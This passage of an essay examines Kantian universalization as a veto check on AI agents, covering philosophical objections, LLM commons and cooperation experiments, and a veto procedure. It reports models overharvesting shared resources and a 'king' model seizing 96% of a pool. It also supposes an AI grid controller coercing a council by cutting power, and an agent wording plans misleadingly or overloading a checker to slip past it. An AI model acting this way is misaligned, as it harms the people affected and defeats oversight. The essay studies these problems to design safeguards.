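- Holly Smith considered judging each rule at the level where it does best, without finally endorsing this. In the table, all three rules do best at full compliance and tie at 100. The proposal helps only if full compliance has costs of its own, as Smith thought it often does.
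- Parfit favours rules that do best at any level of compliance. Keeping defences does at least as well as the others in every column.

A veto component could copy any of these, for example by testing a maxim at 90% compliance as well as 100%. But 90% is arbitrary, and it does not specify who makes up the other 10%. Podgorski's example is a rule that the wealthiest tenth of people should give half their income to charity. If the 10% who reject it are the wealthiest, the rule raises no money. Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*, argues that a later proposal for calculating the rate only moves the problem elsewhere.

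Salomon has a counterexample to a test at any fixed rate of compliance. Suppose global poverty would end if 90% of people who could afford it gave to poverty relief. At present far fewer give, and the people who run the underfunded charities are so resentful that they do more harm than good with the money. Giving passes a test at 90% compliance, although a donation today would hurt the people it was meant to help. The same problem arises at any other rate, because the example can be adjusted so that the charities become harmful just below it. The charities are far-fetched, but it is common for an act to help when most people join in and do harm when few do. A strike by the whole workforce may win a pay rise, for example, while a worker who strikes alone may lose the job.

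Podgorski concludes that the imagined world can mislead because it differs from the actual world in ways the agent can't control, even if it isn't too ideal. He imagines a device that produces endless good things if everyone does a jumping jack at noon every day, and another that destroys the universe if anyone does one while others don't. It would be wonderful if everyone followed a rule of jumping, but one person following it in the actual world, where others don't jump, would destroy everything.

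This criticism applies to vetoes as well as passes. Podgorski thinks that what happens only in remote possible worlds is irrelevant to what anyone ought to do. Imagine a bomb that explodes only if every person on Earth wears a red hat on the same day. The test would rule out wearing a red hat, although nobody could set off the bomb. Forschler argues that a maxim must hold up in every possible situation, including one where everyone follows it. His argument would support that veto unless the maxim mentioned the bomb. Salomon distinguishes the red hat from litter because people who leave their red hats at home, unlike people who don't litter, aren't restraining themselves for anyone's benefit.

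There are other ways to defend a moral theory against these cases. Parfit (2017) maintained that two revisions would make Kant's formula work, one of which is to stop testing maxims understood as policies. Perl (2021), in *Solving the ideal worlds problem*, formulates a rule consequentialism that makes no comparisons with how things might have gone. A component that applied Perl's theory would no longer universalize anything.

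The legal philosopher Liam Murphy objects to assuming any level of compliance. Lawmakers can reasonably expect most people to obey a law because the state enforces it, but a person choosing a moral principle has no such assurance. An AI company is in between, because it can expect 10,000 copies of an agent to follow a maxim it installs in them, but can't expect the same of anyone else they deal with. The negotiating agent may safely state its limit to another copy of itself if it can tell that it is dealing with one.

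The most practical repair is to forecast what will happen if the agent acts and others do what they are likely to do. This would stop the negotiator and the lone disarming state, but the universalization test would then add little in such cases. Podgorski observes that if rule consequentialists broke ties by asking which rule was best in the circumstances, their theory would in practice amount to judging each act by its consequences. Salomon accepts a limited role for asking "what if everyone did that?" He thinks the question identifies one kind of unfairness, which other considerations can outweigh, and that a good answer to it does not make an action right.

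### When success becomes less likely but not impossible

In Forschler's other kind of missed veto, the harm remains when everyone acts on the maxim, but it does not make anyone's goals impossible. The killer who rolls six dice every morning is one example. Forschler thinks many people follow maxims of this general form when they damage the environment or the economy a little at a time.

Suppose a factory owner dumps solvent once a month because this is £100 cheaper than treating it. Each dumping costs each of the 1,000 people in the area £3 in cleaning and medical bills, or £3,000 in total. If all 50 local factories do it, every factory still saves £100 a month, so the maxim achieves its goal. Each resident loses £150 a month, which is unpleasant but leaves most of their plans possible. The maxim passes, although an owner who lives there would be £50 a month worse off than if no one dumped.

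Forschler's remedy begins with the reason for objecting to impossibility, which is just a 100% probability of failure. If it is irrational to will a world in which one's goals can't succeed, it should also be irrational, though less so, to will one in which they are less likely to succeed.

This changes the verdict on the dice. If everyone follows that rule, each person's risk of being killed by it is at most about 32% over 50 years, while each person rolls six sixes only about once in 128 years. Hardly anyone could sensibly accept an almost one-in-three risk of early death in return for less than one expected opportunity to kill for advantage. The owner who dumps solvent also fails, since universal dumping leaves her with less money for her other goals.

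Forschler combines this change with another, which requires the agent to consider the whole range of situations in which people might follow the maxim, not only a world where everyone does. This also deals with disarmament, because a state that disarms among armed neighbours is much less likely to achieve its goals.

But almost everything people do makes somebody's goals a little less likely to succeed. Driving to work slightly increases other people's risk of injury, but it also helps keep shops and hospitals open. The component would have to weigh these effects against each other and determine how large a net loss justifies a veto. The Kant scholar Stephen Engstrom accuses consequentialists of using an "attenuated conception of practical reasoning" when they bring such considerations into Kant's test. Forschler answers that ignoring probabilities is what attenuates it, and accepts that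 his version may turn Kantian ethics into a kind of consequentialism. That is a serious drawback for a designer who wants a check that doesn't depend on weighing outcomes.

### When "everyone" means one agent

Roles create a further difficulty, because they determine who counts as "everyone". *About the Groundwork* argues that owning slaves can't be universal because every slave would then have to own slaves. This argument counts the slaves among those who act on the maxim. A slaveholder could reply that his maxim is "as a free citizen, own slaves, to have my work done". If every free citizen did this, they would all have their work done, so the maxim passes on the practical reading.

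The component has to account for roles. An air traffic controller tells pilots when to land, and if everyone did that, planes would crash. The test would therefore block a necessary job unless the rule being tested included the words "as a controller".

Salomon's advice to test descriptions that would appeal to most people may help here. A rule about what citizens may do would not appeal to slaves, but they too would like others to do their work without pay. If everyone forced others to work for them, nobody would be free to enjoy the result. However, Salomon offers the advice for detecting unfairness in ordinary cooperation, and somebody would have to decide which descriptions appeal to whom.

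The difficulty is greatest when only one agent can hold the role. Imagine an AI system that controls the only electricity grid in a region, with the maxim "as the grid's controller, cut off any district whose council opposes my budget, to get the budget approved". Nobody else can be in these circumstances, so the universalized world is the same as the actual one. The maxim therefore passes if the threat works once, and universalizing can't reveal anything that an ordinary forecast would miss.

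One could broaden the maxim to "when I control something that other people need, withhold it to get my way". The companies that supply the controller with spare parts could do the same, and the grid might fail. Broadening the maxim works only if the controller depends on others. Scott Alexander's blog post *You Kant Dismiss Universalizability* describes a selfish tycoon who is happy for nobody to help the needy, since he will never need help. The post proposes universalizing the method by which people choose their rules. If the tycoon picks a rule because it suits his own position, he has to imagine everyone else doing the same, and he may lose as a result. But the post concedes that this wouldn't trouble a tyrant strong enough to ignore everyone else's rules.

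The post's last suggestion is the *veil of ignorance*, John Rawls's device in which people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. In the grid example, one system controls a grid that a million people depend on. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the controller or one of the million would almost certainly reject a rule that let the controller cut off its critics. The veil also gives the right verdict on slaveholders and tyrants.

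However, the controller has information about its own position, and its plan is coherent given that information. A component that used the veil would test whether a rule is acceptable to people in every position. It could also approve some wrongs that benefit more people than they harm, such as a surgeon's plan to kill one person for organs that would save five. Someone equally likely to be any of the six would have a five in six chance of surviving under that plan, and a one in six chance otherwise.

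| Type of case | What the test returns | Does a known repair work? | What the repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting and not acting both fail, as with growing food | A veto on each option | Yes. Singer's rule replaces both vetoes with no verdict | The component must also test not acting, and a broad description can hide a justified veto |
| Both choices pass, as with the side of the road | A pass for either, so no verdict on which to follow | Yes, where a convention exists and the component checks it | The reason to follow the convention comes from outside the test |
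| A harmless rule depends on others differing, as with tennis | A false veto | Mostly. Adding the missing condition helps | Some free riders can add the same condition, so the component must know what others want |
| A rule is safe only under full compliance, as with disarmament | A missed veto | Partly. Other rates of compliance catch some cases, and a forecast of actual behaviour catches more | The rates are arbitrary, and the forecast does most of the work |
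| Universal action makes goals less likely, as with dumping solvent | A missed veto | Yes, if the component counts lower chances of success | Somebody must set a limit, and the test becomes a comparison of outcomes |
| The maxim mentions a privileged role, as with slaveholding | A missed veto | Partly. A description that appeals to people in other roles helps | Somebody must choose the description, and one that is too broad blocks legitimate jobs |
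| Only one agent can hold the position, as with the grid | A pass, because universalizing changes nothing | Partly. The veil of ignorance blocks the threat | The test no longer looks for incoherence, and may approve sacrificing a few people for many |

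## Language models that are asked what would happen if everyone did it

Somebody has to write down the background facts before Singh's and Olson's systems can derive anything. A language model already contains rough knowledge of lending, shops and fishing, so a developer can skip that step and ask it in ordinary English what would happen if everyone took a given action.

### Running the test in words

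The simplest method is to add the question to the instructions of the model that is acting. Before the agent in the loan story drafts its promise, it would have to consider what would happen if every firm short of money did the same. Alternatively, a separate checking model could receive the rule and the relevant facts, and answer a fixed series of questions:

1. What does the action rely on other people believing or doing?
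2. Would they still believe or do it if everyone in these circumstances acted on the rule?
3. Would the action then still achieve its goal?

For the false promise, the answer to the last question should be no. The checker could also answer "uncertain" and give no verdict. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which compares models' moral judgments across languages, allows this answer alongside "ethical" and "unethical". A separate checker has less reason than the agent to excuse the plan, but if it is a copy of the acting model, it will probably miss the same problems.

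The checker's answers may read like Olson's proof, but its third answer need not follow from its second. A language model produces text that is likely given its prompt, so its verdict may change with the wording even if the facts stay the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this by having the narrator of a moral dilemma add a sentence claiming to have done nothing wrong, or mentioning that friends agree, without changing the events. Adding such a sentence to Olson's premises would leave the proof intact, but an agent could easily include one when describing its own plan to a checker, and it might change the verdict.

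A developer could reword each case 20 times and return a verdict only if the answers agreed. This would catch unstable answers but not consistent mistakes. Alternatively, the model could write the premises and a theorem prover could derive the result. Anyone could then check the derivation, but a false premise about trust would do as much damage as one written by a person.

### GovSim

The best-known experiment with universalization prompts is now mainly of historical interest, since it used models from 2023 and 2024. For *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues built a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model play fishermen who share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then learn what the others caught and discuss it. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent catches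 10 tons from a full lake, 50 tons remain and the lake fills up again. The run ends after 12 months, or earlier if the stock falls below 5 tons.

Most models emptied the lake of fish within a month or two. Two other versions used the same arithmetic but were about sheep on a shared pasture and factories on a river. Across all three versions, the most successful model, GPT-4o, lasted the full 12 months in 53% of runs.

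The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory, modeled on studies of human judgments about fishing, stating that if everyone fished more than a certain number of tons, the lake's fish population would shrink the next month. Average survival rose by four months, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 tons or the equivalent, excluding two cases that had already reached the maximum.

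*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery version. It ran each setup three times for the original study's models and also tested some newer ones.

| Model | Months survived without the sentence | Months survived with it | Tons caught per agent without it | Tons caught per agent with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 29 | 89 |
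| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 20 | 120 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 23 | 66 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 23 | 74 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 27 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 | 26 | 61 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 30 | 20 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 33 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 71 | 116 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 120 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 119 | 120 |

The added sentence helped several weak models a lot, but the two Llama-2 models still emptied the lake in the first month. Three runs is a small sample, but differences as large as 1 month versus 12 are unlikely to be due to chance.

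The original study shows that the benefit also depended on the story. With the added sentence, Llama-3-70B survived all 12 months at the lake and the river but only one month on the pasture. Claude 3 Haiku lasted 12 months at the lake, about ten on the pasture and about two at the river. A model that had understood the consequences of everyone taking too much should have done equally well in all three, because the arithmetic is the same. (The wording may be partly to blame. The river prompt mentions widgets, while the rules count pallets of widgets.)

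### The number or the question?

To apply the universalization test, an agent would have to state its rule, imagine everyone following it, and work out what would happen to the fish. In GovSim, the researchers did this work and gave the agents the result. The agents could do well just by keeping to the number they were given.

GPT-4o's results suggest that the number in the sentence mattered. Its agents already kept the lake going for 12 months without the sentence. Adding it, a warning about what would happen if everyone took too much, raised each agent's total catch in the replication from 71 to 116 tons, or from about 6 tons a month to nearly 10. The agents had probably been unsure how much the lake could support and learned it from the sentence. GPT-4o-mini's agents emptied the lake at once without the sentence, but with it they each caught exactly 10 tons every month.

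Piatti and colleagues also tested whether models could calculate the sustainable catch, assuming that everyone takes the same amount. The added sentence makes this calculation unnecessary. Models that scored higher also tended to survive longer in the simulation, and the scores accounted for about 76% of the variation in survival time. This fits the idea that weaker models failed because they couldn't find the limit themselves, though more capable models may simply do better at everything.

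The number might also act as a hint. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) cites evidence that defaults, suggestions and highlighted information can influence language models much more than they influence people. An agent that sees "10 tons" in its instructions may choose 10 without calculating anything or considering anyone else.

However, facts don't always influence models more than moral appeals do. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) modified GovSim so that agents could vote on laws, including laws that expelled a member when the lake could no longer feed everyone. Adding a note that explained the shortage hardly changed the votes. But changing one sentence about the agents' duties or interests could raise the share who voted to expel themselves from 2.5% to 91%. Voting to expel someone is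 very different from choosing how much to fish, so this result doesn't settle what happened in GovSim.

Separating the explanations would require several versions of the prompt. One would add nothing, and another would state only that the lake can support a catch of 10 tons per person. A third would ask what would happen if everyone caught as much as the agent planned to, without giving a number. A fourth would add an irrelevant sentence of similar length, in case any extra text changes behaviour. A fifth could give a false limit of 15 tons. If all five agents followed it, they would take 75 tons in the first month and the remaining 25 would grow back to only 50, so an agent that worked out the consequences should reject the limit.

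No published study seems to have made this comparison in GovSim. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (2026) uses similar controls in a game about whether one hospital should send emergency supplies to another. It compares neutral padding with text that describes the situation and text that states a norm.

### Newer models

Some newer models can manage a shared resource without the prompt. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a pool of $120. The money left after each round doubled, up to the original $120. Five of the six models in the main comparison, including GPT-5 and o3, kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run.

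This result may not show progress, because one of the five models was GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied GovSim's lake in a month, and Borah's game is easier. An agent can take at most $30 a round, and it also earns a share of what remains in the pool. Taking $30 earns the agent $10 but lowers its share of the remainder by $7.50, so it gains little by taking the maximum.

Rehm's standard lake is closer to the original. Each of the five agents needs seven units of fish a round to stay in the game, and a full lake can supply 50. Rehm tested eight fairly recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When the agents couldn't make laws, 72.5% of runs lasted all 12 rounds, but only 52.5% did so without any agent starving. The strongest current models might do better, but these results show that the problem was not limited to the models of 2024.

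A model can know the sustainable limit and still exceed it. In a separate quiz, Borah asked models to choose a sustainable amount to take from the pool, and GPT-4o-mini got every question right. But in a version of the game where one agent, the king, moved last and could take everything that was left, GPT-4o-mini as king took 96% of the remainder, and the pool collapsed after one round. A prompt that only stated the sustainable share would have given the king information it could already work out.

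More reasoning doesn't reliably lead models to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents each received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute to a common fund, which grew by 60% before being divided equally. Llama-3.3-70B contributed nearly 19 tokens on average, but o1-mini, which is trained to reason at length before answering, contributed about 5. The paper associates such failures with reasoning aimed at maximizing the agent's own payoff. A model can use its reasoning to work out how to profit from others' cooperation, so a checker has to specify which question to reason about.

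### Do models look for contradictions or weigh outcomes?

A prompt can improve an agent's behaviour without raising Kant's question of whether the agent's plan would still achieve its goal if everyone adopted it. GovSim adds a sentence predicting that the stock will shrink and leaves the agent to decide whether that matters. Awad and colleagues likewise use universalization to consider only how well things would go.

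Two earlier examples would make a good test of a checking model. The rent increase is harmful but coherent when universalized, while the clockwork-train collector's maxim is incoherent but nearly harmless. A model that blocks the rent increase and allows the collector's plan is probably weighing outcomes, even if its explanation uses Kantian terms.

No published experiment seems to make this comparison. Gemini appealed to consequences when Sanwoolu asked it about the inefficient oven, but that was a single conversation.

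Existing studies measure related abilities. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) treats universalizability as applying the same principles consistently across contexts. Consistency alone would not be enough for a veto, since a model that always approved of fraud would be consistent. *MoReBench* (2025) comes closer because it scores a model's reasoning as well as its conclusion, using more than 23,000 criteria written by people. A companion set of cases tests reasoning within particular moral theories.

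*One Model, Many Morals* uses a second language model to label the stages in a model's reasoning, one of which is "consequence weighing". A developer could use such labels to find checks that weighed consequences instead of testing for a contradiction. However, the labels would miss a checker that weighed outcomes but mentioned only contradictions in its written explanation.

Using human judgments as the standard could make the problem worse. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), prompts that follow the structure of human moral reasoning bring models' judgments closer to people's. But in the fishing studies, people's judgments followed total welfare even when the agent's plan would still have worked. Training a checker to match those judgments would therefore teach it to weigh outcomes.

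Asking several models together might not help either, because *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models' moral judgments became more utilitarian in groups. A developer who wanted several opinions could ask each model separately.

### When "everyone" is a copy

When an AI agent asks "what if everyone did this?", it may be partly predicting what will happen, not just imagining it as a person would, because many of the others may be running the same model. Suppose an online service can handle 1,000 requests a minute, and 400 copies of an assistant each send two a minute. One copy has urgent work and considers sending five. If only that copy did so, the total would rise from 800 to 803. But if the other copies have similar work and reason in the same way, they will also send five, and the service will fail under 2,000 requests.

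Philosophers disagree about whether this gives a single copy a reason to hold back. Supporters of *evidential decision theory* think it does, because the copy's choice to send five is evidence that the others will do the same. Supporters of *causal decision theory* disagree, because the copy's choice doesn't cause theirs. A developer can largely avoid this dispute, since changing the software changes what all the copies do.

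*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to information about how similar another player is to them. It used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Without this information, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%.

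Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but not at all above that. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

A simple calculation shows why a model might switch from cooperating to defecting when the other player is less similar to it. Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. If a model takes 80% similarity to mean an 80% chance that the other player makes the same choice, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, so the model should cooperate. At 60% similarity, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 2.6, so it should defect.

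The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely mentioned total welfare. They seem to have cooperated because they expected the other player to do the same, rather than because they thought defecting was unfair. If so, their cooperation is only as reliable as their predictions of what the other player will do. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so a false score could lead an agent to cooperate with someone who exploits it.

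Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players. If each of 19 other copies has an independent 95% chance of making the same choice, the chance that all of them do is about 38%. This matters when a plan needs everyone to take part, but much less at a lake where eight users of a new hook are enough to kill the fish.

Kundu and colleagues propose a formal model similar to the one for moral consumers, in which a shopper imagines that each of the other people copies her with probability κ. The shopper's κ expresses a moral attitude, while the corresponding number for copies of an AI model estimates how they will actually behave. A developer could measure that number by giving many copies the same case.

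The developer would need to include the copies' different instructions in that measurement. Kundu and colleagues cite research in which cooperation depended on whether models expected to reason alike, rather than on whether they were the same model. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for either a selfish or a public-spirited user, then simulated users who imitated whoever was earning more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total welfare was low. Two copies of a model may therefore act quite differently if one works for a more selfish user.

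A forecast about copies also can't replace the universalization test. If all 20 fishers want the new hook but only three rely on the same AI agent, the forecast may include only those three, while the test still includes all 20.

### Anthropic's guidance on scale

Anthropic uses a similar argument about scale to explain why Claude should be honest. Its constitution asks Claude not to tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that it is in an "unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in Claude later. The constitution also asks Claude to be careful about nudging people towards its own opinions, since this could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

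These arguments concern the combined effect of Claude's own behaviour across all its conversations, so they don't require anyone else to lie. A Kantian objection to the white lie would apply equally to a person with one friend, because if everyone praised every gift, praise would no longer convince or please anybody. Anthropic's argument is closer to the forecast about copies, and it gives a widely used model a stronger reason for honesty than it gives a model with few users.

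## From a finding to a veto

A theorem prover or a language model can run the test, but an action that fails it still goes ahead unless another part of the system blocks it. No published system seems to handle every step from proposing an action to blocking it, though existing prototypes and proposals suggest a procedure.

### The procedure

1. The agent submits the action it is about to take, or its decision not to act, together with its instructions and its plan.
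2. The component decides whether to run the test. It skips the test if a fixed rule already forbids the action, if the same maxim passed recently and the facts haven't changed, or if waiting would do more harm than a wrong answer. It also skips the test, and uses another check, where the designers know that universalizing misleads.
3. A separate parser writes the maxim, with its circumstances, action and goal. It then writes one or two other accurate descriptions of the same plan.
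4. The component collects the background facts and notes how certain they are.
5. It works out the universalized world.
6. It checks whether the action would still be possible there and still achieve its goal, and whether that world would defeat something every agent must want.
7. If the maxim fails, the component also tests simply not doing the action.
8. It blocks the action if the maxim fails under every description and not acting passes. It passes the action if the maxim passes under every description. Otherwise it returns no verdict.
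9. The system carries out the output. After a block, the agent receives the reason and may propose something else. After a pass, the action goes on to any other safety checks. After no verdict, the system follows a default that its designers chose in advance.
10. The component records the maxim, the facts and the output, so that people can look for mistakes.

In the loan story, sending the false promise fails at step 6 and not sending it passes at step 7, so the component blocks the message. The agent learns that its plan relied on lenders believing a promise it expected to break, and it can write an honest request instead. The component gives no verdict on the heir who plans to "destroy a collection of cells", because his plan passes under that description but fails when described as "kill for money".

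Step 2 matters most for fast decisions and for unusual positions. A self-driving car can't wait for a proof before it brakes. Universalizing is the wrong check for an AI that is choosing which side of the road to drive on, or for one that is the only controller of a power grid.

Singh sketches an "ethics engine" made up of an input parser, the test and an output parser. Steps 1 to 3 belong to the input parser, steps 4 to 7 to the test, and the rest to the output parser, which turns a judgement into an instruction for the agent. Singh built only the test. A theorem that an action is prohibited doesn't specify what the agent should do next, which leaves much of the veto's design to the output parser.

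### Earlier systems that screen actions

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. It sits between the software that chooses an action and the motors and weapons that carry it out. The governor permits lethal force only if no prohibition applies and a rule of engagement requires it. One prohibition covers targets near a cultural landmark. If the governor suppresses an attack, the robot resumes its mission, and the governor reports which constraint was responsible to the planning software and the human operator.

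*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) puts the check earlier. Its *normative supervisor* removes forbidden actions from the list of possible moves, and the agent picks the best one left. The supervisor was tested on the arcade game Pac-Man, with a rule against eating ghosts. Without it, an agent trained to score highly ate about 1.7 ghosts per game and won 90.9% of 1,000 games. With it, the agent ate about 0.04 ghosts per game and won 90.7%. The supervisor's theorem prover took about a millisecond per decision.

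Filtering in advance works in Pac-Man because the agent has at most five moves. An agent that writes letters has too many possible messages to list, so a universalization veto would usually have to check a finished draft, as the governor does. Both older systems start from prohibitions that people wrote, whereas the universalization test is supposed to derive the prohibition, which takes longer. Designers could run the test on common maxims beforehand and let a fast supervisor enforce the results.

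The Pac-Man tests also show how a veto can disable an agent. The researchers added a rule against entering the squares with the pellets that make ghosts edible. The agent could still win without those pellets, but it won only 13.9% of games, partly because it had learned to play without the rule. The supervisor kept removing its preferred move, and the agent sometimes stood still instead until conditions changed or a ghost ate it. When a broader rule put whole regions of the maze off limits, including food the agent needed, the agent lost every game.

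An agent that writes loan applications could similarly get stuck proposing slight variations of the same blocked message. Training it to anticipate the rules might help. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) train agents to minimize penalties for breaking norms. But such penalties could also teach an agent to word its plans misleadingly.

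### What to do without a verdict

When the search for a contradiction runs out of time, Olson's default forbids the action, while Singh's axiom doesn't.

| Result of the search | Olson | Singh |
|---|---|---|
| The program finds a contradiction | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The program shows that there is none | Permissible | Not prohibited |
| The program runs out of time | Forbidden by default | No prohibition, so nothing stops the action |
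| A fact that would reveal the contradiction is missing | Permissible, if the remaining facts are consistent with the maxim | No prohibition, so nothing stops the action |

Neither approach protects against missing facts, so at step 4 the component has to check whether it has the kinds of facts the case needs.

People and agents could also exploit a timeout. If the system allows undecided actions, an agent can get a bad plan approved by making its maxim too complicated to analyse in time. If the system blocks them, an outsider can stop the agent from working by sending it complicated requests.

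The system can pass an undecided action, block it, refer it to a person or try another test. The best choice depends on what mistakes cost and how often undecided actions are wrong. Suppose that letting a wrong action through costs £10,000, blocking an acceptable one costs £50, and asking a person who always answers correctly costs £5. If 1% of undecided actions are wrong, the average cost per case is £100 for passing them all, £49.50 for blocking them all and £5 for asking. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, passing them all is cheapest, at £1 per case. A designer could therefore let undecided changes to a meeting time through and refer undecided payments to a person. A payment can usually wait for the person's answer, but a warning about a gas leak can't.

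A veto component should also report different causes of a missing verdict as different problems. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the Pac-Man supervisor that treats a failure of the reasoning software the same way as a situation where every move is forbidden. In both cases the supervisor gets an empty list of permitted moves and looks for the "lesser evil" by scoring each move by the number of norms applied minus the number defeated. This is sensible when Pac-Man is trapped between two ghosts, but if the rules contradict each other, someone needs to repair them.

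### Blocking a decision not to act

Suppose an agent handles repairs for a block of flats. A tenant writes on a freezing Friday that her heating has failed, and the agent decides to leave the message until Monday. Its maxim is "ignore people's urgent problems when helping would cost money, in order to save the money". This fails for the same reason as Kant's maxim of never helping. But the component has no outgoing message to stop. Blocking the inaction would mean requiring the agent to do something, such as call an engineer or deliver a portable heater, and a veto doesn't let the component choose between these.

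One might try to derive the required action by testing more maxims. The philosopher Onora O'Neill proposed comparing a maxim with its *contrary*, a maxim that can't be everyone's law at the same time as the first. If a maxim passes and its contrary fails, acting on the maxim is obligatory. If both pass or both fail, acting on either is permissible but not obligatory.

Kahn shows in *On the Expressive Limits of Kant's Universalizability Tests* that this method contradicts itself because a maxim has many contraries. For example, "become a doctor and not an engineer" and "become an engineer and not a doctor" both pass, while a plan to live by terrible crimes and become neither fails. Comparing medicine with engineering makes medicine merely permissible, because both maxims pass, but comparing it with crime makes it obligatory, because the criminal plan fails. By the same reasoning, engineering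 is obligatory too.

One repair is to call a maxim obligatory only if every contrary fails, but nobody can test infinitely many contraries. Another is to consider just two options, doing something and not doing it. Kahn accepts that if only one of two options is permissible, it is obligatory, but argues that agents never have just two. Someone deciding whether to help a friend move house might act on "help friends", "help friends move" or "help friends, but not when they are moving".

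A related example from Kahn affects step 7 of the procedure. The maxims "never help anyone" and "help racists commit murder" are contraries, and both fail. O'Neill's rule would make both merely permissible. A component that returned no verdict whenever a maxim and one of its contraries both failed would also lose its veto on helping the murderers. It should therefore compare helping the murderers only with not helping them, which passes.

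The component can still reject the decision to ignore the tenant. It can send the decision back, explain why it failed and set a deadline for another proposal. If the agent offers nothing acceptable by then, a person takes over. For less urgent requests, the component also needs a record of past decisions. One refusal doesn't show that an agent has a policy of never helping, but an agent that has turned down its last 200 requests probably has one.

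### When acting and not acting both fail

Suppose an agent working for a shop has promised a manufacturer to keep secret a test report showing that a heater can catch fire, and a customer asks whether the heater is safe. Revealing the report fails, because nobody would share secrets if everyone revealed them whenever it was helpful. Keeping quiet also fails, because nobody could rely on being warned if everyone kept promises to hide deadly dangers. The component therefore blocks neither action and returns no verdict under step 8, so somebody still has to decide between keeping the promise and warning the customer.

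Kant wrote that duties can't conflict, but Wright points out in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* that laws can. For example, one law might require drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbid stopping in front of military bases. The two conflict if an official puts up a stop sign outside a base. Wright therefore interprets Kant's claim as a demand that lawmakers remove conflicts from the laws they enforce.

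A program can't leave the conflict in place. In standard logics of obligation, if you must stop and must not stop, you must do both. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every action becomes obligatory. Some logics avoid this by limiting what follows from a conflict, but Wright objects that they still don't settle what the driver should do.

Wright's program finds the consistent ways to resolve a conflict and lists the exception that each one needs. In one example, the law requires punishment for killers and forbids it for minors, and a minor has killed someone. The program can make an exception to either rule or to both. Making an exception to both leaves the case undecided, so Wright adds a line that requires a ruling. In another example, a person shoots an attacker in self-defence. The program at first finds one answer that forbids the shooting and one that permits it. Criminal law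 settled this long ago, so Wright writes self-defence into the rule against murder as an explicit exception, and only the answer permitting the shooting remains.

In the heater case, the component would show both failed maxims to a person, who might write "keep secrets, except when someone's life depends on knowing". This qualified maxim probably passes, because manufacturers could still share most documents. The agent shouldn't write the exception itself, because it could tailor one to its task. Wright gives a more general reason from Kant, who thought that disputes about rights need a public authority because no individual's private judgement can bind everyone else.

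This approach is slower than counting broken norms, but a count could give equal weight to a broken promise and a house fire. Exceptions need careful design. In one version of the Pac-Man game, an agent that had eaten one ghost was allowed to eat any others. It ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with about 43 under the simple ban, and it broke the original rule more often. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra points affected its learning and led it more often into places where it couldn't avoid eating a ghost. They suggest withholding rewards that result from breaking a norm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) also builds on *defeasible* norms, which apply unless something overrides them.

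### How many vetoes would be correct?

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false vetoes if wrong actions are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong. If the test blocks 80 of those and 5% of the other 9,900, then 495 of its 575 vetoes are false.

| | Wrong actions | Acceptable actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 80 | 495 | 575 |
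| Allowed | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 vetoes, about 14%, are correct. The component is still useful because it reduces the share of wrong actions among those that go ahead from 1% to about 0.2%. But if a person spends five minutes reviewing each veto, the reviews take about 48 hours, most of them spent on acceptable actions. A reviewer who sees six false vetoes for every correct one may start approving everything.

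Catching more wrong actions would barely raise the share of vetoes that are correct. If the test caught all 100 wrong actions, about 17% of its vetoes would be correct. If it still caught 80 but wrongly blocked only 0.5% of acceptable actions, about 62% would be correct.

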